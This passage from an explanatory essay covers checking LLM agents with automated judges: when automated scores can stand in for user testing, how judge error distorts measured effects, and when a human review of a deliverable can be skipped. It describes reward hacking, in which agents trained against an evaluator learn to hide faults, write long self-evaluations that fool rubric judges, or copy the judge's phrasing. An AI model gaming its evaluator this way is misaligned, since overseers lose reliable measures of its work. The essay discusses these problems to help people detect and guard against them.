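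A later approach is to check, across many trials, whether the drugs that improved the surrogate more also improved the true outcome more. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) adapts this to products built on language models. Each past change to a product counts as one trial, and the developer checks whether the changes that raised an automated score most also helped users most.

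Schultzberg proves that either condition can hold without the other, so the answer can differ from what Prentice's criterion suggests. Even a small difference in the judge's accuracy between versions can make an improvement look like a decline. In one calculation, the new version is 2 points better, but the judge recognises its good answers 3 points less often than the old version's. The measured effect is then −0.25 points, and testing more answers makes that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

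Even with a good score, a team can make few decisions without testing on users. In Schultzberg's main numerical example, the effects measured by the score explain 60% of the variation in the real effects, and the team accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help. Using the score alone, it could release 14% of changes and drop 6%, but it would have to test the other 80% on users. An operator with a handful of agent versions has too little history for this method, so she has to audit each new version. Bodhwani and colleagues, whose recalibration failed on new customer types, also recommend a fresh audit whenever the configuration changes.

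### Training the agent against its evaluator

The invented new version got more approvals by accident, but training can produce the same result systematically. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + the judge's biases + random noise

Training raises the score in whatever way is easiest. With the lenient evaluator, turning a bad deliverable into a good one raises its chance of approval from 60% to 95%, a gain of 35 points. Disguising its faults perfectly would raise the chance to 100%, a gain of 40 points, and may take less work than fixing them.

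The evaluator's instructions and model stay the same, but its specificity falls because the agent now produces the kinds of bad work the evaluator misses. If specificity fell from 40% to 10% while the operator's acceptance rate stayed at 60%, the false approval share would rise from 29.6% to 38.7%. Error rates measured before the training would be out of date.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for this. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from another family grades the same answers as the training judge. If the training judge were always too generous by the same amount, the two scores would rise and fall together. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger model's falls, the agent is learning to raise the training judge's score without giving better answers. The stronger model can be wrong too, so having the operator grade a sample of the answers would be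 a better check, though slower.

*RubricArmor* (2026) traces the finding to a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, in which training against a learned score eventually lowered the score from a reference model. Written criteria don't prevent this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an observation that models learned to write long evaluations of their own work, which fooled judges using a rubric.

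It can also happen without training the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a self-improving system in which an edit with no real content raised the score by matching the judge's phrasing. Choosing among many prompts or versions by their approvals creates the same pressure. The operator should keep her audit judgements out of whatever process improves the agent, or the agent will adapt to those too.

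### When can a deliverable skip review?

For a single approved deliverable, the operator can compare what a review costs with what it is likely to save. She should skip the review if:

chance of false approval × cost of a missed fault < cost of review

With a false approval share of 29.6% and a review that takes 20 minutes, she should skip the review only if finding a fault later instead of at review would take less than 20 ÷ 0.296, or about 68 minutes, of extra time. At this share, the extra time must be less than about 3.4 times the length of the review, however long the review takes.

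The limit changes with the difficulty of the work, as the earlier variations on the example show.

| Work | False approval share | Skip a 20-minute review if a missed fault costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks (operator would accept 90%) | 6.6% | 5 hours |
| The original 1,000 deliverables (60%) | 29.6% | 68 minutes |
| Harder tasks (30%) | 59.6% | 34 minutes |

The operator should also allow for sampling error. In an audit of 100 deliverables, the agent would approve about 81, and the operator would reject about 24 of those. The 95% interval for the share of approvals she rejects is about 21% to 40%, and at 40% the limit drops from 68 minutes to 50. But if a review catches only 80% of faults, it saves less, and the limit rises from 68 minutes to 84.

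Once the operator starts skipping reviews, she stops learning whether the rule still works. Schultzberg makes the same point about releasing software on automated scores alone, and recommends testing a random share of the changes that would otherwise go straight to users. The operator can likewise review a random share of the deliverables the rule lets her skip, update the false approval share, and apply the rule again.

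The operator needs much more evidence when faults are rare but very expensive. If a missed fault costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the share of false approvals has to be below 0.1%. To show that with 95% confidence, she would have to audit about 3,000 approved deliverables of that kind without finding one she would reject.
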